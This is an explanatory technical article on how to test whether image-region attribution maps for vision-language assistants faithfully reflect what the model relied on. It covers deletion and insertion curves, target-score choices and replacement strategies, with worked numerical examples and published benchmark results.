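# Testing whether image-region maps for vision-language assistants are faithful

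## What a region map claims and what it means to test it

A vision-language assistant is an AI model that takes an image and a written question about it and writes an answer. A region map, also called a heat map, saliency map or attribution map, scores each part of the image by how much it contributed to the answer. The scores are usually shown as a layer of color over the picture. People mostly want these maps for checking the model's output. In an example from *AnswerMap* (2026), a radiologist reading a generated report needs to know which part of the image a statement came from. A map is faithful if it reflects what the model relied on. Researchers have proposed many ways to compute maps, and the results often look convincing, but it takes an experiment to find out whether they are faithful.

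An assistant is shown a photograph of a tennis match and asked, "Is there a tennis racket?" It answers yes, and the region map highlights the racket. But suppose the model would have answered yes from the court alone, even with the racket painted out. The answer is correct and the map looks right, yet anyone who trusts the map is wrong about where the answer came from. The question appears in Ky, Ghamizi and Cordy's *Measuring Cross-Modal Synergy* (2026). They used a human-drawn box in place of a map, and removing the image patches inside it hardly changed the model's confidence. They attribute this to the text, which can be enough for an answer without any picture. In the example here, the other evidence is the court, which is in the picture.

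### How an assistant reads an image

Most assistants have the three parts that *Vision Inference Former* (2026) lists: a vision encoder, a connector and a language model. The encoder cuts the image into small square patches and computes a vector (a list of numbers) for each. The connector, often a small neural network, converts these vectors to the format of the language model's input. The converted vectors, called visual tokens, join the question's tokens (words or pieces of words) in one sequence.

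How fine a map can be depends on how the model divides the image. Gemma 3, an open model from Google, takes an image of 896 by 896 pixels and cuts it into a 64 by 64 grid of 4,096 patches, each 14 pixels wide. According to *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026), the model then averages neighboring patches down to a 16 by 16 grid, so the language model receives 256 visual tokens, each representing a square 56 pixels wide. A racket seen from across the court might fill one or two of these squares. The encoder also mixes information between patches before the language model receives the tokens, so the token at the racket's position can contain information about the court around it.

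The language model writes the answer one token at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, given the image I, the question Q and the answer so far, and picks one:

P(aₜ | a₁, …, aₜ₋₁ ; I, Q)

A vision-language assistant outputs only text. The *ZAYA1-VL-8B Technical Report* (2026) explains that its model is not trained to predict visual tokens. Nothing in this process records where in the image an answer came from, so someone has to reconstruct it afterwards.

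Testing a reconstruction means changing the image and observing how the answer changes, which is difficult when the answer is free-form text. An image classifier has a fixed list of classes, so a tester can track its confidence in "racket" while removing pixels. An assistant may write a different sentence when part of its image is masked, and the word under study may no longer occur in it. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) decided against such tests for this reason in *Token Activation Map to Visually Explain Multimodal LLMs*.

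Teacher forcing avoids most of this. The tester feeds the original answer back to the model with the altered image and records the probability the model gives each token of that answer, without having it generate anything new. Multiplying these probabilities (or adding their logarithms) gives the probability of the whole answer. Xing, Kuo and colleagues (2025), in *Where do Large Vision-Language Models Look at when Answering Questions?*, point out that this takes only one pass through the model. The target score is the single number whose change a test tracks.

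Teacher forcing leaves two parts of the objection unresolved. Li and colleagues also objected to the computation needed to rerun the model for every token and every region, which teacher forcing only reduces. The second problem is that the model reads the earlier words of the answer as well as the image. When Xing and colleagues blurred a painting completely and forced the answer "Leonardo da Vinci", the later pieces of the name stayed about as probable as before, because the beginning of the name makes the rest predictable. This hardly matters for a one-word "yes". *AnswerMap* avoids forcing by asking the question again and counting how often the answer changes, but this misses any loss of confidence too small to change the answer.

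### The families of map

Some maps come straight from attention. In each layer of the language model, every token draws on the tokens before it in proportions called attention weights. A raw attention map shows how much weight the answer puts on each visual token. Attention rollout multiplies the weights of successive layers to trace attention back from the answer to the image. Achtibat, Vakilzadeh Hatefi and colleagues point out in *AttnLRP* (2024) that neither method is specific to a particular output, so the map for "yes" need not differ from the map for "no". Visual tokens may also receive little attention. Zhang, Quan and colleagues found in *From Redundancy to Relevance* (2024) that these tokens accounted for less than 2% of total attention after the third layer.

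Other methods use gradients, which measure how much an answer's score would change if some value inside the model changed slightly. Grad-CAM, first developed for image classifiers, uses gradients to weight the features in a late layer, then adds them up at each position. Gradient-weighted attention multiplies each attention weight by its gradient, keeps the positive products and accumulates them over the layers. *GLIMPSE* (Shen, 2025) extends this to whole sentences by giving some layers and answer tokens more weight than others.

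Relevance propagation starts from the answer's score and distributes it backward through the model layer by layer, keeping the total constant, until every visual token has a share. AttnLRP adapts this method to transformers, the type of network behind these assistants, by adding rules for operations that the older rules handled badly, such as those inside attention.

Another group of methods treats the model as a black box. Occlusion covers one cell of the image at a time and records how far the answer's score falls. RISE covers many random sets of cells and averages the results, which takes 4,000 to 8,000 model runs per map according to *AnswerMap*. Optimized masks use a search instead of trial and error. The method that Xing and colleagues adapted from iGOS++ looks for a small region whose removal lowers the target score and whose restoration brings it back. Removal tests measure nearly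 the same thing, so a good result on one is less surprising for an optimized mask than for the other methods.

Two maps designed for these assistants recur in the tests. The Token Activation Map (TAM), from Li and colleagues, scores each visual token by how strongly it activates the word being explained in the model's output layer. It then subtracts what earlier words seem to have contributed, because otherwise the map for "fork" also highlights the plate mentioned just before it. Finally, it filters out the remaining specks. LLaVA-CAM, from Zhang and colleagues, adds up the scores of all the answer's tokens, computes a Grad-CAM-style map for the sum, and averages the maps from several copies of the image with random noise added.

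### The claim behind the colors

The numbers in these maps are proportions, slopes, shares and drops in probability. A person looking at the colors takes all of them the same way: the answer came from here. To test that, one has to turn it into a statement about what would have happened otherwise. Had this region been different, the answer would have been less likely. Write a for the original answer and I′ for the image with region R replaced by something else. The effect of the region is then

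effect(R) = log P(a | I, Q) − log P(a | I′, Q)

and a map is faithful to the degree that the regions it scores highly have large effects and the regions it scores low have small ones. (What to put in the place of R is a real choice, and it changes the results.) Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, had already proposed treating heat maps over text like this, as claims about relevance that one can stress-test by erasing words. They also spelled out an assumption underneath, without endorsing it: that each part of the input contributes independently of the others.

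That assumption fails for the tennis photograph. If the racket and the court are each enough for a yes, removing either one has almost no effect, though removing both would change the answer. Removing the racket also has no effect if the model doesn't use it at all. Showing the racket on an otherwise empty image, and checking whether a yes becomes more likely, can distinguish the two cases. *AnswerMap* describes this as the difference between necessity and sufficiency. A region is necessary if the answer fails without it, and sufficient if the region alone supports the answer. A map that highlights the racket could therefore be right about sufficiency and wrong about necessity. Few maps are labelled to show which of the two is meant, which is a good reason to test both removing a region and showing it alone.

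### Faithful, plausible and correct

Jacovi and Goldberg define plausibility as how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness as how accurately it reflects the model's reasoning. They think explanations that are plausible but unfaithful may be the worst kind, and give the example of a judge who is shown a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, with an explanation that looks sensible but is wrong. They also argue that faithfulness comes in degrees, because any map simplifies what the model did and a determined critic can always find a case where it fails.

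Whether the answer is correct is a third matter. Xing and colleagues show all four combinations of correct or wrong answer and relevant or irrelevant map region in counting questions put to the open assistant LLaVA-1.5. These include a correct count with the map on an irrelevant region and a wrong count with the map on exactly the right objects. *SPD-Faith Bench* (2026) describes similar errors, where attention lands on the right spot but the text gives the object a wrong attribute. It attributes these errors to the model overriding evidence it attends to. That follows only if the attention map is faithful, which is in doubt.

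Plausibility is easy to measure when somebody has marked the object in the image. The pointing game, from *Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop* (2016), takes the single highest point of the map and counts a hit if it falls on the marked object. The other common measures first turn the map into a yes-or-no region by applying a threshold. Call that region B and the marked object G:

- Precision is the share of B that lies inside G.
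- Recall is the share of G that B covers.
- Intersection over union (IoU) is the area that B and G share, divided by the area they cover together.

If the map marks 10 visual tokens, the box around the racket covers 8, and 6 are in both, then precision is 0.6, recall is 0.75 and IoU is 6/12, or 0.5. Lowering the threshold marks more tokens, so recall can rise but not fall, and precision usually falls.

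All of these compare the map with a person's idea of what should matter, so a model that answers from the racket gets the same box as one that answers from the court. A method that outlined whatever object the question mentions, without using the model at all, would score very well on both. Ky and colleagues suspect that TAM and LLaVA-CAM work rather like object detectors of this kind. The problem is even clearer when the assistant wrongly says yes to a picture of an empty court, because a faithful map should show whatever misled it and there is no racket to draw a box around.

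Li and colleagues say that their IoU scores measure plausibility. One of these scores rewards a map for highlighting nothing for words like "the" and "is", on the assumption that such words cannot be read from the image. But Shen reports that these words can determine what the model writes next and often yield clean, meaningful maps. The score therefore relies on a human expectation that may be wrong.

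Comparisons with human attention have the same problem. VQA-HAT is a dataset that records which parts of an image people used to answer questions about it. Xing and colleagues compared their optimized maps with it and found almost no overlap (an IoU of about 0.01) and a rank correlation of about −0.20. Shen, using GLIMPSE on a different model, got +0.25 and argued that the earlier study had viewed the models "through the wrong lens". That may be right, but a higher correlation with people cannot show it, and Shen concedes elsewhere in the paper that human alignment does not guarantee faithfulness. In one of Shen's examples, the question is what type of court appears in a tennis picture. People looked at the player, while the map highlighted the clay surface and the lines. The model answered correctly, and the clay is surely better evidence of the court type than the player is.

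Agreement with people still has some value as evidence. The object people mark is often what a competent model uses, and in Shen's removal test the human attention maps did slightly better than any computed map. Agreement therefore makes a map more believable, but it can't be used to distinguish the racket model from the court model.

### Three kinds of test

To test whether the answer depends on the regions a map highlights, testers remove regions in the order the map ranks them, or restore them to an emptied image in that order, and track the target score. They usually report the area under the resulting curve. In the tennis example, if "yes" stays as likely after the racket is painted over, the map fails as a claim that the racket was necessary for the answer. *Evidence Recomposition and Predictive Context Residualization for Visual Attribution* (2025) separates faithfulness from plausibility,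 as Jacovi and Goldberg asked. It uses IoU to measure agreement with human masks, and tests faithfulness by removing and restoring regions while keeping the answer text fixed. Such tests usually need token probabilities, and many of the maps also need the model's internals, so most published results concern open models of modest size. Ky and colleagues worked with models of 2 to 7 billion parameters and left out proprietary ones, whose interfaces may not reveal the necessary scores.

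Another test checks whether the map depends on what the model has learned. The tester replaces the learned weights with random numbers and computes the map again. If the map still highlights the racket, it was reflecting edges and shapes in the photograph, since the randomized model has learned nothing about rackets. If the map changes, that is only weak evidence that it is faithful, because a map can depend on the weights and still pick the wrong region. Researchers working on image classifiers sometimes run this check alongside a removal test, as *Toward Deployable Bangla Sign Language Recognition with Expert-Validated Data* (2026) does for a network that recognizes hand signs.

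One test is whether the map finds evidence that is known to matter. The tester needs an image in which the model's answer is known to depend on a particular region. The tester can build such an image from scratch, or edit a photograph and check the result, for instance by confirming that the model switches to "no" when only the racket is removed. The map can then be scored with IoU or the pointing game, as in a plausibility test. But a plausibility test uses an annotator's box, which records what a person thinks the model should have used, whereas this test marks a region only after the model's answers have shown that it matters.

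## How deletion and insertion curves are computed for a generated answer

A deletion curve plots the target score as image regions are removed in order, starting with the highest-ranked region in the map. An insertion curve plots the score as the regions are restored in the same order to an emptied image. If the regions the model relied on are ranked highest, the score should drop early during deletion and rise early during insertion. A good map therefore has a small area under the deletion curve and a large area under the insertion curve.

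Both curves come from research on image classifiers. Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, extended an older test, pixel flipping, in which researchers switched the pixels of black-and-white images one at a time in order of relevance. They replaced blocks of 9 by 9 pixels with random noise, most relevant first, and measured the average fall in the classifier's score f over L steps:

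AOPC = 1/(L + 1) · Σₖ [f(x₀) − f(xₖ)], for k = 0, …, L

Here x₀ is the original image and xₖ is the image after k replacements. AOPC stands for "area over the perturbation curve", so a high value is good. They stopped after 100 blocks, about 16% of the image. In *RISE*, Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018) continued until none of the image was left, measured the area under the curve instead, and added the insertion test.

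The area under a complete deletion curve is easy to interpret when the score collapses all at once. *Deletion and Insertion Tests in Regression Models* (Hama, Mase and Owen, 2022) gives the example of a photograph that a classifier confidently labels an albatross. The deletion area is 0.27, which means that roughly 27% of the pixels had to be removed before the classifier stopped labeling it an albatross.

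### The steps

Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Evidence*, describe a complete procedure for assistants:

1. Fix the answer. The model answers once, with the intact image, and the tester keeps the text. Every map then has to explain the same answer.
2. Rank the regions. The map's scores put the visual tokens in order. Yuan and colleagues divide this order into 20 groups of about equal size, because changing one token at a time would take a separate model run for each.
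3. Change the image. For deletion, they blur the pixels belonging to the top group, then those of the top two groups, and so on. For insertion, they blur the whole image and bring the groups back in the same order.
4. Rescore. The vision encoder processes each altered image from scratch, and teacher forcing gives the probability of the original answer.
5. Integrate. The tester plots the scores against the fraction of the image changed and computes the area under the line.

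With 20 groups, each curve needs 21 scores. Blurring the pixels before the encoder runs is a sensible precaution, because if a token were removed afterwards, its neighbors would already contain some of its information.

To write this as a formula, let s(S) be the target score when only the regions in the set S show the original image and all others show the replacement. A map ranks n regions r₁, r₂, …, rₙ from highest to lowest. After k steps the scores are

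Dₖ = s({rₖ₊₁, …, rₙ}) for deletion

Iₖ = s({r₁, …, rₖ}) for insertion

Joining these points with straight lines gives curves D(t) and I(t), where t is the fraction of regions changed. The areas are

deletion area = ∫₀¹ D(t) dt = (1/n) · Σₖ (Dₖ₋₁ + Dₖ)/2

insertion area = ∫₀¹ I(t) dt = (1/n) · Σₖ (Iₖ₋₁ + Iₖ)/2

with k running from 1 to n. Each term of the sum is the area of one strip under the line.

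### A worked example

An example image has four regions, A, B, C and D, and a map ranks them in that order. The model gives its answer a probability of 0.90 with the full image and 0.10 with the empty one. The scores for the steps in between are as follows.

| Regions changed | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion: regions left | ABCD | BCD | CD | D | none |
| Deletion: score | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.10 |
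| Insertion: regions shown | none | A | AB | ABC | ABCD |
| Insertion: score | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.88 | 0.90 |

The four deletion strips have average heights of 0.60, 0.25, 0.175 and 0.125. Each is a quarter of the image wide, so the deletion area is 1.15/4, or 0.2875. The insertion strips average 0.45, 0.825, 0.865 and 0.89, so the insertion area is 3.03/4, or 0.7575. Region A accounts for most of the change in both curves, so it belongs at the top of the map's ranking.

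These raw areas depend on where the curves start and end. If the model had given its answer a probability of only 0.60 to begin with, the deletion curve would have started lower and looked better for it. Testers therefore usually rescale each score by the full-image and empty-image scores:

normalized score = (s − s_empty) / (s_full − s_empty)

The deletion area in the example becomes (0.2875 − 0.10)/0.80, or about 0.23, and the insertion area becomes about 0.82. For a single image, this rescaling never changes which map does best, because it subtracts the same number from every map's area and divides by the same number. It can change which map does best on average over many images, because the division gives more weight to images where the two end scores are close. If the full image scores 0.90 and the empty one 0.88, a meaningless change of 0.01 in the score covers half the scale.

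Using log probabilities instead of probabilities also changes the area. Removing A lowers the probability from 0.90 to 0.30, which is three quarters of the way down to 0.10. On a log scale the same drop is half of the way down, and the normalized deletion area rises from 0.23 to 0.375 even though the map and the model are unchanged. Areas from two papers are comparable only if both used the same scale.

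Yuan and colleagues also replace each deletion score with the lowest score so far and each insertion score with the highest so far, so the deletion curve never rises and the insertion curve never falls. This can only lower the area under the deletion curve and raise the area under the insertion curve. It also hides any case where removing another region brings the answer back, which someone studying the model would probably want to know.

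Other researchers stop the curve early, because maps differ most in their top-ranked regions. Shen reports the average height of the normalized curve over the first 5%, 15% and 30% of the image. *Saliency-R1* (Gong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) uses the same three percentages but reports the height of the curve at each point, so its results measure something different from Shen's even though the two look alike in a table.

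Stopping the insertion curve early can reveal negative scores that the area under the full curve hides. In Shen's test, the top 5% of patches chosen by attention rollout gave an average insertion score of −0.089, which means that restoring them made the answer less likely than the blurred image alone did. Gong and colleagues got negative insertion scores at 5% for all seven methods they tried on one dataset, including their own, though all seven were positive by 30%. When every method fails in the same way, the maps may not be at fault. An image with only a few patches restored looks unusual, and the model may be responding to that.

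All of these areas depend only on the order of the regions. A map that gives A 70% of the total and the others 10% each gets the same areas as one that gives the four regions 28%, 26%, 24% and 22%, although the colors would look quite different to a viewer. Yuan and colleagues therefore also report Magnitude Aligned Scoring, which penalizes the gap between the normalized score and the share of the map's total still in the image. After A is removed, the normalized score is 0.25. The first map has 30% of its total left, a gap of 0.05, and the second has 72% left, a gap of 0.47.

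### Which part of the answer to score

"Yes" is one token, so its probability is the obvious target score. But if the model is asked how many rackets the tennis photograph shows and answers "There are three rackets," the tester has to combine four probabilities or choose among them.

One option is to score a single token. *Evidence Recomposition and Predictive Context Residualization for Visual Attribution* defines the target score as the log-probability of one chosen token given the image and the fixed text before it. This suits maps that explain single words. In this example the word to choose is plainly "three", but the choice is harder in a paragraph-long answer.

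Another option is the mean log-likelihood of the answer, which both Shen and Gong and colleagues use. For an answer of m tokens it is

(1/m) · Σₜ log P(aₜ | a₁, …, aₜ₋₁ ; I, Q)

Dividing by m keeps long answers from scoring lower just because they are long. Yuan and colleagues take the exponential of this mean, which converts it back to a number between 0 and 1. They score the whole response, including the reasoning that the model writes before its final answer. Scoring only the final answer could be misleading. If the reasoning already contains "three rackets", teacher forcing feeds those words back to the model, and "three" stays probable in the final answer however much of the image is removed.

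Xing and colleagues score only the tokens that depend on the image, and they use a log-likelihood ratio to find them. Let Ĩ be a fully blurred copy of the image. The log-probability of the whole answer is a sum over its tokens, so the difference between the two images splits into one term per token:

LLR = log P(a | I, Q) − log P(a | Ĩ, Q) = Σₜ LLRₜ

LLRₜ = log P(aₜ | a₁, …, aₜ₋₁ ; I, Q) − log P(aₜ | a₁, …, aₜ₋₁ ; Ĩ, Q)

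The whole ratio is the effect of a region, as defined earlier, with the entire image as the region. Xing and colleagues keep the set K of tokens whose ratio exceeds a threshold α, leave out the first token of the answer, and add up the log-probabilities of the rest:

K = {t : LLRₜ > α, t ≠ 1}

target score = Σ log P(aₜ | a₁, …, aₜ₋₁ ; I, Q), over the tokens t in K

With invented probabilities for the racket answer, the calculation looks like this.

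| Token | Probability, sharp image | Probability, blurred image | Log-likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| There | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.41 |
| are | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.00 |
| three | 0.80 | 0.10 | 2.08 |
| rackets | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.05 |

A threshold of 1 leaves only "three". The word "There" loses probability because a model that sees only a blur may begin its answer differently, perhaps with an apology. Xing and colleagues note that the first token often determines the structure of the sentence. A drop in its probability reflects a change of phrasing, so they exclude that token by rule.

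After normalization, a token whose probability never changes, such as "are", does not dilute the mean log-likelihood, because it adds the same amount to every score and that amount cancels in the subtraction. Selecting tokens helps by removing those whose probability changes for reasons unrelated to the content, such as "There", which accounts for about 16% of the total drop in the example.

It is unclear how much this matters in practice. When Xing and colleagues used the joint probability of the whole sentence instead, LLaVA-1.5's results on the MMVP benchmark got slightly worse, with the deletion area rising from 0.366 to 0.403 and the insertion area falling from 0.811 to 0.784. On the MMStar benchmark, the deletion area improved slightly, from 0.292 to 0.286. Their maps come from a search that optimizes the target score, so these small differences may reflect how well the search went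 more than which score is the better measure.

The selection rule can also miss words that the model read from the image. A heavy blur keeps a picture's overall colors, so "orange" in an answer about a clay court might stay probable and drop out of K. A one-word answer such as "yes" has only a first token, so the rule has nothing to score. The rule suits full sentences, and Xing and colleagues rewrote multiple-choice questions as open ones to get them.

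### How often blurring barely changes the answer

The same comparison between a sharp and a blurred image shows whether the answer depends on the image enough for a map to have anything to explain. Xing and colleagues counted how often full blur lowered the probability of the original answer by less than 30%, and how often by 30% to 70%. They tested three open assistants on three benchmarks designed to require looking at the image. MMVP, for example, has 300 questions about images that CLIP, a widely used vision encoder, fails to tell apart.

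| Benchmark | Fall in probability | LLaVA-1.5 | LLaVA-OneVision | Cambrian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMVP | under 30% | 25.3% | 16.3% | 3.3% |
| MMVP | 30% to 70% | 16.3% | 15.0% | 7.3% |
| MMStar | under 30% | 7.5% | 4.7% | 4.2% |
| MMStar | 30% to 70% | 10.4% | 5.7% | 5.0% |
| CV-Bench | under 30% | 8.9% | 13.6% | 1.1% |
| CV-Bench | 30% to 70% | 18.5% | 20.2% | 2.3% |

The figures under each model are shares of the benchmark's questions. For a quarter of the MMVP questions, LLaVA-1.5 was nearly as likely to give its answer without a usable image as with one. Cambrian, which combines several vision encoders, depended on the image much more.

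A large fall in an answer's probability is weaker evidence that the answer depends on the image when the answer is long. If blurring lowers the probability of each of 20 tokens by 6%, the probability of the whole answer falls by 71%, although no single token depends much on the image. The table may therefore undercount answers whose content didn't come from the image.

Before drawing any curves, Xing and colleagues discarded the questions on which at least one model showed no clear difference between the two images. That left 35% of MMVP, 47% of MMStar and 34% of CV-Bench. The filter is reasonable because a curve with nearly equal ends is mostly noise, but the published areas under the curves therefore come from fewer than half of each benchmark's questions.

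### Insertion is deletion in reverse

If another map in the worked example ranks the regions D, C, B, A, deletion removes them in that order, and the scores are 0.90, 0.88, 0.85, 0.80 and 0.10. These are the original map's insertion scores in reverse, so the deletion area is 0.7575. The insertion area is 0.2875, so reversing the ranking swaps the two areas.

This happens with any model and any ranking. Write the reversed ranking as q₁, …, qₙ, so that q₁ = rₙ and qₙ = r₁. After k deletion steps under the reversed ranking, the lowest k regions of the original ranking are gone and its top n − k remain:

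Dₖ(q) = s({r₁, …, rₙ₋ₖ}) = Iₙ₋ₖ(r)

The deletion curve of q is therefore the insertion curve of r read backward, so the areas under the two curves are equal. *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain* (2022) states the same identity and adds the condition that the test must run until it has changed every region. The partial results of Shen and of Gong and colleagues don't meet this condition. Both tests must also use the same replacement. Petsiuk and colleagues replaced deleted regions with a constant gray but inserted regions into a blurred image, so the identity doesn't hold exactly for their results. With the running minimum and maximum of Yuan and colleagues, the insertion area is only guaranteed to be at least as large as the deletion area of the reversed ranking.

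An insertion test is a deletion test that removes the lowest-ranked regions first. The area under its curve is high when the answer stays the same after everything the map ranks low is removed, which means the top regions are sufficient for the answer. *MorphoSHAP* (2026), which explains image classifiers, describes insertion in these terms. Ordinary deletion removes the top regions first to test whether they are necessary.

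In research on text, comprehensiveness is the fall in the score when a set of important words is removed, and sufficiency is the fall when all the other words are removed. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) shows that the two measures can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders. The deletion and insertion areas average the corresponding falls over sets of top-ranked regions of every size, and they can disagree in the same way.

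### Two dogs

A photograph shows two identical dogs, one on the left and one on the right, with grass below and sky above. For the question "Is there a dog?", an idealized model assigns "yes" a probability of 0.90 if at least one dog is visible and 0.10 if neither is. For "Are there two dogs?", the probability of "yes" is 0.90 if both dogs are visible and 0.10 otherwise. One map ranks the two dogs at the top. Another ranks the left dog first, then the grass and sky, and the right dog last.

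| Question | Ranking | Deletion area | Insertion area |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is there a dog? | left dog, right dog, grass, sky | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| Is there a dog? | left dog, grass, sky, right dog | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Are there two dogs? | left dog, right dog, grass, sky | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| Are there two dogs? | left dog, grass, sky, right dog | 0.20 | 0.20 |

For "Is there a dog?", the map that leaves out the dog on the right gets the best possible insertion area and the worst possible deletion area, because the left dog is sufficient for a yes but not necessary when the other dog is still visible. For "Are there two dogs?", the same map gets the worst possible insertion area and the best possible deletion area, because a yes requires both dogs. A tester who ran only the insertion test would therefore approve the map for the first question and reject it for the second, and one who ran only the deletion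 test would do the reverse.

Hama and colleagues trace such disagreements to interactions between regions. They divide the score into a part Δᵤ for every set u of regions, where Δᵤ is what the regions in u contribute together beyond what the smaller sets inside u contribute. For insertion this gives

Σₖ Iₖ = Σᵤ (n + 1 − last(u)) · Δᵤ

where k runs from 0 to n and last(u) is the rank of the last region in u to return. A joint contribution counts only from the step at which its last member is back. In "Is there a dog?" each dog contributes 0.80 alone, and the pair contributes −0.80, because the second dog adds nothing. In "Are there two dogs?" neither contributes anything alone and the pair contributes 0.80.

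If there are no joint contributions, Iₖ + Dₖ equals the full score plus the empty score at every step, so the two areas add up to that total and a second test adds no information. Regions A to D come close to this, with areas that sum to 1.045 against a total of 1.00. With the dogs ranked first and second, the sum is 1.20 when either dog is enough and 0.80 when the model needs both. Comparing the sum with the total is a quick way to detect regions that can substitute for each other or that only work together.

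Testers who want a single number sometimes use only one of the two tests. *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) favors deletion because it starts from the real image, while insertion starts from a black image unlike the model's usual inputs. It also observes that deletion gives better scores to maps with sharp peaks, and insertion to maps that spread out. The argument about realism is fair, since a good map causes its big drop while most of the picture is still there. But without insertion, testers no longer check whether the highlighted regions are sufficient to support the answer.

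The alternative is to subtract the deletion area from the insertion area, as *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) does for image classifiers. Reversing a ranking swaps its two areas and flips the sign of the difference, so random rankings average exactly zero. Hama and colleagues prove this for any number of interactions. For the dogs, though, the difference is 0.40 for the map that ranks both dogs on top and 0 for the map that leaves one out, whichever question the model is answering. The one-dog map scores no better than chance on either question, even though it highlights a sufficient region for one and a necessary region for the other.

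## How choices inside the test change which method wins

Grad-CAM clearly beat attention rollout in Shen's test but clearly lost to it in Gong and colleagues' test. Lower scores are better in both. Shen tested the 32-billion-parameter version of the open model Qwen2.5-VL, removing up to 30% of each image, and the deletion area was 0.782 for Grad-CAM and 0.901 for rollout. Gong and colleagues tested the 3-billion-parameter version on image captions. After they removed 30%, the normalized score was 78% with Grad-CAM's ranking and 58% with rollout's.

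The two tests have little in common apart from the methods they compare. Shen used a blurred image as the empty one, while Gong and colleagues used a blank one. Shen averaged the curve up to 30%, while Gong and colleagues read its height at 30%. The images, questions and model size also differed. It's impossible to tell from the two tables which difference reversed the result, but several papers vary one choice at a time or print enough numbers for a reader to make that comparison.

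### What replaces a removed region

A tester who removes a region from an image has to fill the hole with something. Blurring the region removes detail but keeps color. Blacking it out removes the color too, but a black patch in the outline of a racket still shows that there was a racket. Inpainting, which uses another program to fill in plausible content, looks the most natural, but the program works from the surroundings and may paint a new racket into the player's closed hand. The tester can also replace visual tokens after the encoder has run with padding tokens, the filler that brings short inputs up to a fixed length, but neighboring tokens then keep some of the removed information.

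All of these ways of altering the image also make it less like the images the model was trained on. A model that has rarely seen photographs with black squares may become less sure of any answer, which lowers the target score whether or not the squares covered anything useful.

Xing and colleagues tried three replacements for their optimized masks on LLaVA-1.5.

| Benchmark and test | Blur | Blank | Noise |
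|---|---|---|---|
| MMVP, deletion | 0.366 | 0.407 | 0.381 |
| MMVP, insertion | 0.811 | 0.644 | 0.696 |
| MMStar, deletion | 0.292 | 0.317 | 0.295 |
| MMStar, insertion | 0.953 | 0.805 | 0.838 |
| CV-Bench, deletion | 0.402 | 0.403 | 0.392 |
| CV-Bench, insertion | 0.965 | 0.837 | 0.884 |

Insertion is much more sensitive than deletion to the choice of replacement, probably because it starts from an image made entirely of the replacement. On MMVP, switching from blur to blank lowers the insertion area by 0.167. The optimized masks beat the next-best method there by only 0.006, so the replacement matters far more than the choice between the two leading methods.

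Xing and colleagues chose blur, citing these scores and the need to stay close to natural images. The second reason is better, because a replacement that raises the scores may just make the test easier. Blur leaves large shapes and colors in place, and a few sharp patches can then supply the missing detail. Their search for the mask also uses a replacement, and they don't say whether they changed it in the search, the scoring or both.

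Researchers had already met this problem with image classifiers. In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2019) proposed ROAR, short for "remove and retrain". They removed the top-ranked pixels from both the training and test images and retrained the classifier, so that images with holes were no longer unfamiliar. If accuracy stayed high, the removed pixels had not been needed. But the retrained classifier is a different model from the one the map explains, and retraining a large assistant for every map is not feasible.

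*A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022) describes another flaw in tests that remove pixels and retrain the model. The shape of the holes can itself reveal the class, and the retrained model can learn to use it. The paper's alternative, ROAD ("remove and debias"), skips the retraining and fills each hole with a noisy average of the surrounding pixels, which makes the hole's outline harder to detect.

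Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff (2024), in *Decoupling Pixel Flipping and Occlusion Strategy for Consistent XAI Benchmarks*, separated the effect of the replacement from that of the ranking. They compared 40 replacement strategies and found that the methods' order became consistent when they combined removal from the top of the ranking with removal from the bottom, by subtracting the deletion area from the insertion area.

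Subtracting one area from the other helps because it cancels the drop in score that occurs simply because a partly covered image looks odd. Suppose that covering k regions lowers the score by u(k) for this reason, whichever regions they are. Deletion covers 0, 1, 2 and so on up to n regions, and insertion covers the same numbers in reverse. The penalties therefore lower both areas by the same amount, and the difference between them stays the same. The argument fails if the penalty depends on which regions are covered. For example, a black square on a face probably looks odder than one in a night sky.

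### Deletion, insertion and maps that are upside down

Xing and colleagues compared their masks with three older methods: Grad-CAM, gradient-weighted attention and iterated integrated attributions. The last averages gradients over a series of steps from an empty input to the real one, including steps inside the network. These are their results on MMVP, to which this report adds the difference between the two areas.

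| Model | Map | Deletion | Insertion | Insertion − deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-OneVision | Grad-CAM | 0.341 | 0.501 | 0.160 |
| LLaVA-OneVision | Gradient-weighted attention | 0.528 | 0.589 | 0.061 |
| LLaVA-OneVision | Integrated attributions | 0.576 | 0.551 | −0.025 |
| LLaVA-OneVision | Optimized mask | 0.305 | 0.778 | 0.473 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | Grad-CAM | 0.679 | 0.441 | −0.238 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | Gradient-weighted attention | 0.778 | 0.418 | −0.360 |
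| LLaVA-1.5 | Integrated attributions | 0.401 | 0.805 | 0.404 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | Optimized mask | 0.366 | 0.811 | 0.445 |

On LLaVA-OneVision, Grad-CAM is the best of the three older methods by deletion and the worst by insertion. The same happens on MMStar and on LLaVA-Bench, a set of open-ended questions. Removing a Grad-CAM map's top-ranked regions quickly hurts the answer, but showing only those regions does little to restore it. This can happen when the question is whether there are two dogs and the map marks only one. Gradient-weighted attention does best by insertion, so the choice of test changes which method wins.

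The negative differences for LLaVA-1.5 are stranger. A random ranking averages zero, so Grad-CAM and gradient-weighted attention do much worse than chance on this model. On MMStar, gradient-weighted attention finds regions that matter but ranks them last. Its deletion area is 0.869 and its insertion area is 0.283. Reversing the ranking would swap the two, giving a deletion area of 0.283, slightly better than the optimized mask's 0.292, and a respectable insertion area of 0.869.

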